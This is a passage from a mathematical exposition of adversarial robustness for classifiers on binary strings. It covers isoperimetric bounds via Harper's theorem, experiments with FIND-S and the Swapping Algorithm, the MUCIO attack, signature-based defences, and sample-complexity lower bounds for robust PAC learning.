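The last row uses a stricter test, which Diochnos and colleagues attribute to Suggala and colleagues (2018). h(x′) must differ from both c(x) and c(x′), and the initial risk is then subtracted. With two labels, h(x′) can differ from both only if c(x) and c(x′) are equal. This test therefore counts the strings that the classifier labels correctly but an attacker can turn into errors without changing the correct label. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) includes the same conditions in its definition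 of an adversarial example. It also gives the ground truth a third value for inputs that belong to no relevant class, such as an image of noise.

The definitions differ most clearly for a perfect classifier. Suppose the correct label is the string's parity, meaning whether its number of ones is odd or even, so that every flip changes the label. A perfect classifier then has a corrupted-instance risk of 100% after one flip, but an error-region risk of zero. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* uses this example to argue for the error-region definition. Under the uniform distribution, once the attacker can flip one bit, the corrupted-instance risk can be zero only if every string has the same correct label. Otherwise, some two strings that differ in one bit have different correct labels.

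### Majority vote is the hardest answer to change

Harper's theorem also limits how well a classifier can resist a change of its answer, whether or not the new answer is wrong. Let n be odd, and let A and B be the sets of strings that the classifier labels 1 and 0. We call the classifier balanced if each set contains half of all strings. A string in B changes its label within r flips exactly when it lies in the r-expansion of A, and the same holds with A and B exchanged. The prediction-change risk is therefore

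(|Aᵣ| − |A| + |Bᵣ| − |B|) / 2^n.

By Harper's theorem, each of the two expansions is at least as large as that of a Hamming ball containing half the hypercube. Majority vote minimizes both, because its two classes are the balls of radius (n − 1)/2 around 11…1 and 00…0. Heilman (2020), in *Designing Stable Elections*, presents this result in terms of voting and credits the argument to Daniel Kane. For every k, majority rule has the fewest combinations of votes whose outcome an adversary can alter by changing up to k votes, among all balanced voting methods for two candidates.

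Since majority vote has the smallest risk for every number of flips, it also has the largest average distance to a change of answer. If S is the number of ones in a random string, majority vote changes its answer after |S − n/2| + 1/2 flips. For three bits, the strings 000 and 111 need two flips and the other six need one, so the average is 1.25. For large n, the average of |S − n/2| is close to √(n/(2π)), and no balanced classifier can have an average distance above about

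√(n/(2π)) + 1/2 ≈ 0.40√n.

By the normal approximation, an attacker limited to s√n flips can change a balanced classifier's answer for at least a fraction 2Φ(2s) − 1 of all strings. This fraction reaches one half at 0.34√n flips, or 34 flips for 10,001 bits. The corresponding error-region bound for an initial risk of 1% is 117 flips. The 34-flip bound does not depend on how often the classifier is wrong, so it applies even to a perfect one.

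The bound here depends on the balance of the classes instead of the initial risk used in the error-region bound. Heilman extends the result to unbalanced voting methods, for which the best choice is a majority vote with a shifted threshold. A classifier that almost always gives the same answer can be far harder to change than majority vote. With three or more candidates, the argument might require a new version of Harper's inequality, and Heilman considers it unclear whether anyone can prove it.

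*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) avoids this difficulty by bounding each class separately. Its bound applies to any class that contains at most half of all images with N colour values, each stored with a fixed number of bits. For every t > 0, the fraction of the class that keeps its label under every change to at most 2 + t√N values is less than 2e^(−2t²). A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has N = 10,000. With t = 1.63, fewer than 1% of the images in the class keep their label under every change to at most 165 pixels.

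The bound is a fraction of the class, so it also holds for very small classes. The √N growth is the best possible. Dai and Gifford show this with a classifier that compares the sum of all colour values with half the maximum possible sum, which is a majority vote for images.

### Three definitions applied to monotone conjunctions

A monotone conjunction outputs 1 exactly when all the bits on a chosen list are 1. Diochnos and colleagues used these functions to compare the definitions, with one conjunction as the ground truth c and another as the classifier h. Let m be the number of bits that appear in both lists, u the number missing from h, and w the number wrongly included in h. Then c uses a = m + u bits and h uses b = m + w.

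The classifier wrongly outputs 1 if all its b bits are 1 and at least one missed bit is 0, which has probability 2^(−m−w)(1 − 2^−u). It wrongly outputs 0 with probability 2^(−m−u)(1 − 2^−w). Adding the two gives the initial risk

μ = (2^w + 2^u − 2) · 2^(−m−u−w).

The average number of flips that an attack needs depends on the definition.

| Definition | Average number of flips |
|---|---|
| Error region, h ≠ c | Between min(a, b)/16 and min(a, b) + 1 |
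| Error region, h = c | Infinite |
| Prediction change | Exactly b/2 + 2^−b |
| Corrupted instance | Between b/4 and b + 1/2 |

The prediction-change value follows from counting zeros. A string with j zeros among the classifier's b bits needs j flips to change the answer from 0 to 1, and j averages b/2. When j = 0, the answer is already 1 and a single flip changes it, which adds 2^−b to the average.

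For the corrupted-instance definition, the same kind of count gives exactly b/2 − w·2^(−a−1) + 2^(−m−u−w), which is inside the published range and very close to b/2 when the ground truth uses many bits. The values under both definitions therefore depend mainly on the length of the classifier's list, while the error-region value depends on the shorter of the two lists.

### FIND-S and the Swapping Algorithm

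FIND-S is a standard algorithm for learning a conjunction from labelled examples. It starts with a list of all n bits. Whenever it receives an example labelled 1, it deletes the bits that are 0 in that example. It never deletes a bit that belongs to the ground-truth conjunction, because those bits are all 1 in every example labelled 1.

Diochnos and colleagues ran FIND-S on 100-bit strings with an error target of ε = 0.01 and a permitted failure probability of δ = 0.05. By a standard formula, these settings require 7,232 training examples. They tested 30 ground-truth sizes between 1 and 100 bits, with 500 runs per size. Every run used a new random ground truth and a new training sample, and they estimated robustness on another 10,000 random strings.

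For ground truths of up to 8 bits, FIND-S found the exact list, so the error-region robustness was infinite. For 20 bits or more, it almost always returned the full list of 100 bits, because it deletes bits only when the training sample contains an example labelled 1. A random string satisfies a 20-bit conjunction with probability 2^−20, so the expected number of such examples in the whole sample is 0.007.

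The resulting classifier outputs 1 only on the string 11…1. A random string is on average 50 flips away from it, and the experiments gave about 50 flips under both the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. Under the error-region definition, the attacker needed only about half as many flips as there are bits in the ground truth.

If the classifier's list contains the whole ground truth, the errors are the strings with a 1 at each of the a true positions and a 0 at one or more of the w extra positions. The average distance to the nearest such string is a/2 + 2^−w. The last column of the table below gives √(n ln(1/μ)/2), the upper bound on the average distance from McDiarmid's inequality.

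| Bits in the ground truth | Initial risk | Prediction change, corrupted instance | Error region | Upper bound for error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5 × 10^−7 | 50 | 10 | 26.3 |
| 50 | 8.9 × 10^−16 | 50 | 25 | 41.6 |
| 75 | 2.6 × 10^−23 | 50 | 37.5 | 51.0 |
| 99 | 7.9 × 10^−31 | 50 | 50 | 58.9 |

An average of 50 flips on 100-bit strings is consistent with the limit of about 1.17√n, which is 12 flips at this length, because that limit assumes an initial risk of 1%. With a 99-bit ground truth, the classifier is wrong on only one of the 2^100 strings, and the average distance to any single string is n/2. A single string is a Hamming ball of radius 0, so this classifier is as robust as Harper's theorem allows at its error rate.

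The Swapping Algorithm comes from Valiant's work on evolvability, which models evolution as a form of learning. It keeps one conjunction at a time and considers adding a bit, removing one, or swapping one for another. It estimates the accuracy of each candidate on a sample, then moves to one that is clearly better, or to one of about equal accuracy if none is better. With ε = 0.01, the conjunction never exceeds 8 bits. For longer ground truths, the algorithm settles on a conjunction of 8 bits, which has an error rate of at most 1%.

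For ground truths of 20 bits or more, the three definitions gave nearly the same robustness for the Swapping Algorithm, about 4 flips according to the formulas. The classifier's list is now the shorter one, so all three values are close to half its length. Diochnos and colleagues observe that FIND-S is consistently at least as robust as the Swapping Algorithm. With a 20-bit ground truth, the error-region averages are 10 flips for FIND-S and 4 for the Swapping Algorithm. However, FIND-S also has a much lower error rate, about one in a million compared with 0.4% for the Swapping Algorithm.

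FIND-S also shows why someone might reject the error-region definition. With a 20-bit ground truth, nearly every random string has the correct label 0, and the classifier outputs 0. If the attacker sets the 20 relevant bits to 1, the correct label becomes 1 but the classifier still outputs 0. The definition counts the new string as an adversarial example, even though the attack changed the correct label and not the classifier's output.

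### The same budget can change the correct label

Researchers usually call a perturbation adversarial only if a person would give the altered input the same label as the original. Harper's theorem shows that limiting the perturbation to order √n flips does not guarantee that the correct label stays the same on the hypercube. The bound on prediction change holds for any balanced function, so we can apply it to the ground truth instead of the classifier. If each of the two correct labels applies to half of all strings, s√n flips can change the correct label of at least a fraction 2Φ(2s) − 1 of strings.

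The budget that raises the risk from μ to one half has 2s = −Φ⁻¹(μ), so it can change the correct label of at least about a fraction 1 − 2μ of all strings. For an initial risk of 1%, this means the same 1.163√n flips can change the correct label of at least about 98% of strings. With 10,000 bits, the attacker has 117 flips, while the average distance to a string with the other correct label is at most about 40.

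The objection weakens only gradually as the ground truth becomes less balanced. If the rarer label covers 10% of all strings, flips within the budget can still change the correct label of at least 85% of all strings. If the rarer label covers 1%, they can still change the correct label of at least 50%. We can be sure that most strings keep their correct label only when the ground truth is constant or nearly constant.

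The 1,000-bit classifier that attains the error-region bound always outputs 1, so every newly successful attack changes the correct label from 1 to 0. Its prediction-change risk and strict hybrid risk are both zero for any number of flips. If we swap the classifier and the ground truth, no attack changes the correct label, but the error-region bound stays the same.

Dai and Gifford apply the objection to human judgement. They imagine a person in a room who labels images on a monitor, or gives no label if none fits, while a computer stores each decision so that repeated images get the same answer. This procedure is a classifier, so their bound applies to it. Suppose the person leaves at least half of all possible images unlabelled because they look like static. Then for most of the labelled images, changing on the order of √N pixels can make the person give a different label or none. Dai and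 Gifford describe these changes as small but clearly visible, so the number of altered pixels is a poor measure of whether a person would notice the change.

### What the attacker has still achieved

The right definition of an adversarial example depends on whether the attacker alters the object itself or only the record of it that reaches the classifier. Altering the object may change its correct label, but a classifier that mislabels the string it receives is still wrong. For example, a spam filter that passes a spam message has failed, even if the sender wrote the message by editing a harmless one. When a string is damaged in transmission, the receiver wants the label of the original, so the corrupted-instance definition is appropriate.

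With a balanced ground truth and a budget of 1.163√n, the prediction-change and corrupted-instance risks also stop being useful measures of a classifier's quality. Both are at least about 98% even when the ground truth is used as the classifier, and learning cannot correct this because that classifier is already perfect.

Harper's theorem also provides a stronger reply to the objection, at the cost of more flips. Suppose the ground truth is balanced and the classifier errs on 1% of the strings with each label. The errors with a given correct label then make up 0.5% of the hypercube. Expanding a set of this size to three quarters of the hypercube takes at most

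√n · (Φ⁻¹(0.75) − Φ⁻¹(0.005)) / 2 ≈ 1.63√n

flips for large n. At most half of all strings have the other correct label, so the expansion contains at least a quarter of the hypercube with the original label. That is half of the strings with that label. Applying this to both labels, we find that for at least half of all strings, the attacker can reach an error that has the same correct label as the original.

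For 10,000 bits, this takes 163 flips instead of 117. The strict hybrid risk is then at least 49%, after subtracting the initial 1%. The argument requires the classifier to make errors on strings with each correct label. If it makes none on strings whose correct label is 1, an attacker who must preserve that label can never succeed against those strings.

These attacks preserve the correct label, but they may still be easy to notice. The intermediate strings may have the other label, since the argument compares only the first and last strings.

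### Objections from the paper's reviewers

One reviewer of the paper by Diochnos and colleagues considered its novelty limited because the error-region definition differs from earlier ones only when small changes can alter the correct class. Research on adversarial examples usually concerns perturbations that do not alter the correct class, and for these the definitions agree. The 98% figure shows that small changes can alter it when the ground truth on the hypercube is balanced, so the choice of definition matters there. But the figure also supports the reviewer's wider doubt, because the theorem then covers many attacks that most researchers would not call adversarial examples.

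The same reviewer found the isoperimetric argument similar to that of Gilmer and colleagues for spheres, but did not know of an earlier use of it for adversarial examples on the hypercube. Another reviewer wanted to see a learning problem in which the robustness of a monotone conjunction plays an essential role. That reviewer felt that the reply had not settled the question of significance, but still raised the paper's score for its rigour. (The reviewers also questioned the assumption of uniform inputs.)

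The first reviewer also called it counter-intuitive that a classifier's adversarial risk can be lower than its ordinary error rate when labels are noisy. Comparing h(x′) with the observed label of x avoids this, because the attacker can always leave x unchanged.

The theorem still applies with noisy labels if c gives each string's more frequent label and μ measures disagreement with c instead of the error rate on noisy examples. If the noise reverses a fraction η < 1/2 of the labels, independently of the string, and the classifier's measured error rate is e, then

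μ = (e − η)/(1 − 2η).

With 10% noise, an error rate of 10.8% corresponds to an initial risk of μ = 1%, and the bound is 1.16√n flips. Using 10.8% as the initial risk would give 0.62√n flips, too few to guarantee a risk of one half.

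## Can an attacker find the right bits to flip?

The isoperimetric bound shows only that most strings have an error nearby, not how to find it. An attacker who can test whether any given string is an error can find suitable flips in polynomial time, still using only O(√n) of them.

### Flips chosen without looking

Flipping bits at random leaves the risk at μ, because a uniformly random string stays uniformly random. Flipping the same bits in every input also leaves it at μ, because each resulting string comes from exactly one original.

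The attacker could try many random flip patterns on the same input and test each result. This is easy without a limit on flips, because one in 100 random strings is an error. The attacker can submit the first error found in place of the input, which takes about n/2 flips.

Random search fails with a budget near √n flips. Suppose n = 10,000 and the errors form the ball of radius 4,884 around 00…0, which has measure 1.04%. A string with 5,000 ones is 116 flips from the nearest error. If the attacker flips 116 random bits, they reach an error only if every flipped bit was a one, which has probability about 6 × 10^−36. Even flipping 1,000 random bits produces an error only about once in 16,000 attempts.

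Image classifiers are also more vulnerable to chosen changes than to random ones. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, trained networks to separate pairs of classes of small colour photographs. For the median pair, an attack that used the network's gradient succeeded on 90% of test images. For each image where the attack succeeded, they then tried 2,000 random perturbations, each up to five times as large as the attack's. At least one of these caused an error for only 2.6% of the images.

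### Reading the string bit by bit

The polynomial-time attacks read the string from left to right and track p, the probability that the string ends up in the error region E if the bits already processed stay as they are and the remaining bits are random. p starts at μ and ends at 1 if the string is in E and 0 otherwise.

*Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) describes an attack that chooses which bits to change by comparing the resulting change in p with a fixed threshold τ. At the positions the attack leaves alone, p drifts randomly, by about τ√n in total. τ must be well below μ/√n to keep this drift from taking p down to 0, and the attack may then need as many as 1/τ changes.

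For a target risk of ρ, their bound on the average number of changes is

(2/μ) · √(n ln(2/(1 − ρ))).

Raising the risk from 1% to one half takes up to 235√n bit flips, which exceeds the length of the string unless n is above about 55,000. The bound stays near √n only if the initial risk μ is at least 1/polylog(n), that is, if it shrinks no faster than some power of 1/log n. Once μ falls to about 1/√n, the bound is of order n and no longer useful.

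Etesami and colleagues remove this restriction with MUCIO (MUltiplicative Conditional Influence Optimizer), an algorithm that measures changes in p as ratios. For fair bits, its rule simplifies to flipping the next bit if keeping it would multiply p by e^(−λ) or less, where λ is of order 1/√n.

A bit that would take p to 0 always fails this test, so the algorithm flips it. This means p never reaches 0, and if the values of p are exact, the final string is always in E.

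### Why the number of flips stays near √n

The proof tracks ln p, which rises from ln μ to 0. Since the next bit is fair, its two values change p to (1 + g)p or (1 − g)p, for some g between 0 and 1.

If g is at least 1 − e^(−λ), the algorithm sets the bit to the better value. This raises ln p by at least ln(2 − e^(−λ)), which is close to λ. Half the time the bit already has the better value, so ln p rises by about 2λ per flip on average.

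If g is smaller, the bit stays random. The average change in ln p is then ½ ln(1 − g²), a loss of at most about λ²/2. Over n positions, the losses add up to at most nλ²/2. Writing F for the average number of flips, we get, up to lower-order terms,

2λF − nλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/μ).

A small λ makes the algorithm spend flips on tiny gains, while a large λ lets too many losses through. The best choice is λ = √(2 ln(1/μ)/n), which gives

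F ≤ √(n ln(1/μ)/2).

For μ = 1% this is 1.52√n, the same as McDiarmid's bound on the average distance to an error. Etesami and colleagues prove a bound twice as large, 3.03√n, for every product distribution. The factor-of-two improvement is specific to fair bits, because under other distributions the original symbol may almost always be a bad one.

### The algorithm on a ball

For the ball of radius 4,884 in 10,000-bit strings, λ is about 0.030. A 0 always raises p and a 1 always lowers it, so the algorithm only changes ones to zeros. It makes this change whenever the number of ones so far exceeds a limit that gets stricter later in the string.

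Near the start, the limit on the number of ones is about 19 above half the number of bits read. It is about 55 below half after 5,000 bits and about 112 below half after 9,000. If a string has few ones early on, the algorithm flips no bits until the count reaches the limit.

MUCIO flips at most about 153 bits on average. No attack that always reaches the ball can average less than about 116, the mean distance to it. An attacker who knows the ball can reach this minimum by counting the ones in the whole string and flipping just enough of them. MUCIO decides on each bit before reading the next, so it sometimes makes flips that later bits make unnecessary.

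### What polynomial time costs

Membership queries reveal only whether a given string is in E, so MUCIO estimates p by completing the current prefix with random bits many times and counting how many of the resulting strings are in E. If p becomes very small, nearly every completion falls outside E and the estimate is unreliable, so the algorithm stops once p falls below a set fraction of μ. With a suitable threshold, this happens for at most a fraction δ of strings. The running time is polynomial in n, 1/μ and 1/δ, so the attack also works on classifiers with error rates as low as 1/n or 1/n².

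A fixed limit per string takes more flips than a limit on the average. Etesami and colleagues show that, with exact values of p, the algorithm makes k or more changes with probability at most e^(nλ² − kλ)/μ. Setting λ = k/(2n), we find that

2√(n ln(1/(μδ)))

changes are enough for all but a fraction δ of strings. Raising the risk from 1% to one half therefore takes at most 4.60√n changes, about four times the isoperimetric bound. (In their final choice of parameters, the printed budget multiplies ln(1/μ) and ln(1/δ), up to constants, where their main theorem adds them. The tail bound supports the sum.)

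The number of queries is polynomial but can be very large. For n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, the proof requires estimates of p with a relative error of about 4 × 10^−12, and sampling to that accuracy takes more than 10^22 queries per estimate. When p is 1%, estimating it with a relative error of 1% would take about a million queries, but the proof doesn't cover estimates that rough.

In other spaces, the known efficient attacks can move the input much farther than the existence results require. For standard Gaussian inputs in n dimensions, Etesami and colleagues convert their algorithm into an attack that moves the input a straight-line distance of order n^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors, while the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees an error within a distance that doesn't grow with n.

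The same algorithm makes the poisoning attack on training data efficient. The attacker can run it as the examples arrive, because each decision depends only on the examples seen so far.

### Why the search has to leave the neighbourhood

Etesami and colleagues prove that no attack that tests only strings within a few hundred flips of the input can efficiently find an error within that distance for every error region.

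A non-adaptive attacker chooses all its queries before learning any answers. Suppose the error region is a ball that contains half of all strings and has a random centre. A typical string outside the ball is of order √n flips from it. The attacker doesn't know the centre, so if it flips d bits, about half of the flips lead away from the centre, and the net progress is only about √d. The chance of progress of order √n is roughly e^(−cn/d) for some constant c. If d is at most n^0.9, for example, this chance is so small that polynomially many queries almost certainly all miss.

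Adaptive queries don't help the attacker if every query stays within the allowed number of flips. The search ends at the first query that finds an error, so every earlier query found none. The attacker could have assumed those results and written the list of queries in advance.

An efficient search therefore has to query strings that differ from the input in more bits than the attacker is allowed to flip. MUCIO does this because it fills in the unread bits at random, so about half of them differ from the input.

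A ball of errors with an unknown centre shows how distant queries help. Let n = 10,000 and let the radius again be 4,884. The attacker finds an error after about 100 random queries, then flips its bits one at a time until the string leaves the ball. The last string inside is 4,884 flips from the centre, so flipping any one of its bits gives another error only if the flip leads towards the centre. Testing all 10,000 bits reveals the centre, and the attacker can then move any input to the nearest error. The search takes about 20,000 queries at most, almost all of them far from the input.

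These lower bounds apply to attackers who learn only whether a string is an error. An attacker who can read the network's weights or numerical output has more information. The greedy searches of De Palma and colleagues, for instance, used the numerical output.

### Access to the ground truth

Testing whether a string is in the error region requires its correct label, so Mahloujifar and Mahmoody give their attacker access to the classifier, the ground truth and a source of random inputs. If the correct labels come from people, someone must label the string in every membership query, and MUCIO makes a great many queries.

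This gives the attacker an advantage over the defender. A defender who could obtain c(x′) for every incoming string would return it and never make an error. The efficient attack therefore applies when correct labels are available while the attacker prepares the attack but not while the classifier is in use.

An attacker who only wants to change the classifier's answer doesn't need the ground truth. MUCIO works for any target set, including the set of strings that the classifier labels 1, and for that set the attacker needs only the classifier's answers. If the set contains half of all strings, moving a string into it takes an average of at most about √(n ln 2/2) ≈ 0.59√n flips.

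### Positions fixed in advance

Some attackers control only certain positions, such as the readings from a few faulty sensors. Suppose the attacker must choose the positions before seeing the input but can set them to any values after seeing it.

Against a ball around 00…0, the best choice is to set all t controlled bits to 0. The other n − t bits contain (n − t)/2 ones on average. For a ball of measure 1%, whose radius is n/2 − 1.163√n, the risk reaches one half when

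t ≈ 2.33√n,

or about 233 positions for 10,000 bits. Half of these bits are already 0, so the average number of actual flips is again 1.163√n. The attacker doesn't need to see the input at all in this case. Overwriting differs from a fixed flip pattern, because whether a bit flips depends on its original value.

Other error regions are much harder for such an attacker to reach. The influence of a position is the fraction of strings for which flipping that bit moves the string into or out of E. When the attacker gains control of a position, the share of strings that can reach E grows by half of that position's influence. The edge-isoperimetric inequality implies that some position has an influence of at least order 1/n, which only shows that order n positions are enough. Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved in 1988 that, for a set of constant measure, some position has an influence of at least order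 log n/n. Adding the most influential remaining position at each step therefore raises the risk from 1% to one half with order n/log n positions.

Ajtai and Linial showed in 1993 that this is nearly the best possible. They constructed sets of constant measure for which an attacker needs at least order n/log² n fixed positions to have a substantial effect, which is far more than √n for long strings.

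The attacker does better by choosing positions while reading the string. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody credit Lichtenstein and colleagues (1989) with an attack of this kind on collective coin tossing. In collective coin tossing, n participants each announce one random bit, and a fixed rule turns the bits into a joint result. The attacker takes over participants one by one, each time before seeing that participant's bit, and can push the result in a chosen direction by taking over on the order of √n of them.

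When bits are biased, an attacker may need to see a bit before deciding whether to change it. Suppose each bit is 1 with probability 4.6/n and only 00…0 is an error, so the initial risk is about 1%. An attacker who sees the whole string can reach 00…0 by changing only 4.6 bits on average. An attacker who has to choose positions before seeing their bits must control about 85% of all positions to raise the risk to one half.

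For fair bits and an initial risk of 1%, the following budgets are enough to reach one half for every error region.

| What the attacker can do | Budget |
|---|---|
| Apply random flips or a fixed pattern | None is enough |
| Fix the positions in advance, then choose their values | Order n/log n positions |
| Read in order, claiming positions before seeing their bits | Order √n positions |
| Read in order, seeing each bit before deciding | 1.52√n flips on average |
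| See the whole string first | 1.163√n flips per string |

The last two rows assume unlimited computing time.

### Computational hardness as a defence

Encryption with a short key is secure only because attackers have limited computing power, and a classifier might be protected in the same way. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) uses digital signatures to construct classification problems where this works. The holder of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, forging a signature is infeasible in polynomial time.

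The first construction starts with any classifier h that is vulnerable to a few bit flips. Each new input consists of an original input x, a short signature of x and the public key. The new classifier returns h(x) if the signature is valid and otherwise reports tampering, which counts as a failed attack.

An attacker who changes x needs a valid signature for the new x. The attacker could sign it with a new key pair, but would then have to replace the public key in the input. An error-correcting code protects that key, so replacing it takes a number of flips proportional to its length n. With fewer flips, a polynomial-time attacker can barely raise the classifier's error above its ordinary rate. An attacker with unlimited time can try every possible signature until one is valid. Because the signature is short, this adds only polylog(n) flips to those needed against h.

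In a second construction, the classifier always returns a label. Inputs with label 1 carry n copies of a valid signature, and inputs with label 0 carry n copies of an invalid one. The classifier returns 1 if at least one copy is valid. Changing its output from 0 to 1 requires forging a signature, and changing it from 1 to 0 requires damaging all n copies. The classifier makes no errors without an attack and almost none against polynomial-time attackers. An attacker with unlimited computing power can forge a single copy for every input with label 0, which raises the risk to one half.

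These constructions are consistent with the polynomial-time attacks because their inputs don't follow a product distribution. At every step, MUCIO relies on the bits being independent, so that changing one leaves the rest of the string as plausible as before. If the string contains a signature, changing one bit of the message makes the signature invalid.

Garg and colleagues also define success differently, using the corrupted-instance test. If we defined the ground truth in the second construction by whether a valid signature is present, the classifier would be correct even on forged inputs, and its error region would be empty.

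For uniform bits and a constant error rate, computational hardness can increase the number of flips an attacker needs by at most a constant factor. Errors exist within 1.163√n flips of half of all strings, and MUCIO finds errors for about half of them within 4.60√n flips. The theorems don't settle whether any classifier is safe from efficient attackers at budgets between these two values.

Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. When random inputs are easy to generate, unlimited attackers can succeed noticeably more often than efficient ones only if some problems in NP (the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check) are hard even for typical instances. This is because finding a string within b flips that the classifier labels wrongly amounts to finding values that make a logical formula true, so an efficient method for solving such formulas would let efficient attackers succeed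 as often as unlimited ones. They leave open whether a natural task such as image classification can have this kind of protection against efficient attackers.

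## How accurate must a learned classifier be to withstand the flips?

To keep its adversarial risk below one half against b√n flips, a classifier must have an initial risk below about Φ(−2b). This threshold comes from solving the normal limit of the isoperimetric bound for the initial risk. It is 2.3% for b = 1, about 3 in 100,000 for b = 2 and about 1 in a billion for b = 3. A learner may need an enormous number of examples to reach such error rates. For some simple learning problems, it needs very many even when the attacker flips far fewer than √n bits.

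### The error rate that a budget allows

To withstand a budget of r flips when n is even, a classifier must have an initial risk below the exact threshold BSize(n/2 − r, 1/2). With n = 10,000 and r = 100, this threshold is 2.3%, the share of strings in layers 0 to 4,899 plus half of layer 4,900.

An adversarial risk of one half is a weak target. To keep the risk below 1% against the same 100 flips, the initial risk must be below Φ(−2.33 − 2), or about 8 in a million.

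These error rates are necessary but not sufficient, because they assume that the errors form a ball, and scattered errors are much easier to reach. Very low error rates are also hard to confirm. To show with 95% confidence that the initial risk is below 1 in a billion, a tester needs the classifier to label about 3 billion random strings without error.

### Budgets proportional to the length of the string

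Suppose the attacker can flip a fraction q of the bits, with q below 1/2. The initial risk must then be smaller than the measure of a ball of radius pn, where p = 1/2 − q. To bound the size of this ball, we use the binary entropy

H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Toss a coin n times that shows heads with probability p. A particular sequence with i heads has probability pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. Since p is below 1/2, this probability falls as i grows, so every sequence with at most pn heads has probability at least 2^(−nH₂(p)). These probabilities add up to at most 1, so the ball contains at most 2^(nH₂(p)) strings. The initial risk must therefore be below

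2^(−n(1 − H₂(1/2 − q))).

The exponent can't be improved, because the ball contains at least 2^(nH₂(p))/(n + 1) strings when pn is a whole number.

For q = 10%, the bound is about 2^(−0.029n). With 1,000 bits, the bound is 2 × 10^−9, while the exact limit is 1.1 × 10^−10. With 10,000 bits, the initial risk must be below 10^−87. For small q, the bound is close to e^(−2q²n), and it becomes e^(−2b²) when the attacker flips b√n bits.

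### From accuracy to training examples

In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Valiant introduced in 1984, the learner receives m random strings with their correct labels. The ground truth belongs to a known set of functions, the concept class. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must output a classifier whose error rate is at most ε.

A classifier with an error rate above ε agrees with all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If the class contains N functions, the probability that any such classifier survives is at most Ne^(−εm). A learner that outputs any surviving function therefore succeeds with

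m = (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε

examples. There are 2^n monotone conjunctions, the functions that output 1 exactly when all bits on a list are 1. For n = 10,000 and δ = 5%, the formula gives the following numbers.

| Flips to withstand | Initial risk must be below | Examples sufficient for that initial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3% | 305,000 |
| 200 | 3.2 × 10^−5 | 219 million |
| 300 | 9.9 × 10^−10 | 7 trillion |

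The last column is enough for the required accuracy, but not necessarily for robustness.

### The exponential lower bound

*Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) proves that some learning problems need very large training sets. The theorem has two main assumptions. The inputs must come from a normal Lévy family, such as uniform bits under Hamming distance. The concept class must also contain pairs of functions that disagree on small fractions of the inputs, at every scale down to exponentially small. Monotone conjunctions satisfy the second assumption, because the conjunction of the first k − 1 bits and the conjunction of the first k bits disagree on a fraction 2^−k of all strings.

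The proof chooses two functions that disagree on at most 1/(100m) of the inputs. With probability at least 99%, none of the m training examples falls in this region, so the learner can't tell which function is the ground truth. On each string in the region, its classifier is wrong about one of the two. For at least one of them, the initial risk is therefore at least half the measure of the region, which is of order 1/m. By concentration of measure, a budget of order √(n ln m) raises the adversarial risk to 99%. A learner that withstands r flips therefore needs at least

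2^(Ω(r²/n))

examples, where Ω hides a constant factor in the exponent. This holds even if the learner may have an adversarial risk of 90% and fail with probability 49%.

Suppose the ground truth is one of two conjunctions on n = 10,000 uniform bits, and the two disagree on a fraction 2^−28 of all strings. With probability above 99%, a learner with 2.6 million examples sees no string on which they disagree, so it cannot tell which one is the ground truth. For one of the two, its initial risk is then at least 2^−29, and by Harper's theorem 300 flips raise the adversarial risk above one half.

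The bound becomes exponential in n only if the learner must withstand every budget that grows more slowly than n. For a single budget of r = n^0.9 flips, the exponent is on the order of n^0.8. At r = √n the bound is a constant, and it exceeds every polynomial only when r grows faster than √(n log n). Diochnos and colleagues left open the exact budget at which robust learning starts to need more than polynomially many examples.

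The assumption about close pairs is essential. A parity function outputs whether a fixed list of bits contains an odd number of ones. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings, so each random example eliminates any given wrong one with probability one half. When n = 10,000, a learner can identify the ground truth from 10,010 examples with probability above 99.9%, and its error region is then empty. Gourdeau (2023) therefore treats parities under exact learning in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*.

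If an attacker can also remove training examples, no amount of data is enough to learn a classifier that withstands the flips. Suppose two conjunctions disagree on a fraction 2^−10 of all strings, and the attacker deletes every training example in that region, about one in 1,000. However many examples remain, the learner can't tell the two conjunctions apart, so its initial risk is at least 2^−11 for one of them. For strings of 10,000 bits, about 165 flips then raise the risk to one half.

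Under the corrupted-instance definition, earlier papers found that robust learning needs only polynomially more examples than ordinary learning. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody object in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning under Evasion and Hybrid Attacks* that these results can be trivial for large budgets, because they guarantee only a risk close to that of the best possible classifier, which may itself fail on almost every input. Under the error-region definition, the ground truth always has an adversarial risk of zero, so the only difficulty is learning it.

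### One flip is enough when the distribution is unknown

Ordinary PAC learning works for every input distribution. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* proves that no comparable guarantee is possible against even one flip, except for trivial classes, which contain either one function or two functions that disagree on every string.

Suppose the ground truth is either the first bit or the second bit, and these two bits are equal in every input. Every training example then has the same label under both functions, but flipping the first bit makes them disagree. Whatever classifier the learner outputs, its adversarial risks for the two possible ground truths add up to at least 1. One of them is therefore at least one half, however many examples the learner has, even though the classifier's initial risk can be zero.

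Any non-trivial class contains two functions that agree on some string and disagree on another. If we change one string into the other one bit at a time, some flip takes us from a string x where they agree to a neighbour where they disagree. If every input is x, the learner gets no information about the neighbour from the examples, but the attacker can reach it with one flip. The published proof uses a distribution that gives every string positive probability but rarely produces an informative example.

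Robust learning can also be computationally hard when ordinary learning is easy. For example, we can start with a problem that no efficient algorithm can learn, repeat each input bit 2k + 1 times, and append the correct label as a final bit. An ordinary learner can read the label from the last bit. An attacker with k ≥ 1 flips can change that bit, so a robust learner has to solve the original problem. The original input can still be recovered, because k flips can't change the majority in any block of copies.

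### The log n threshold

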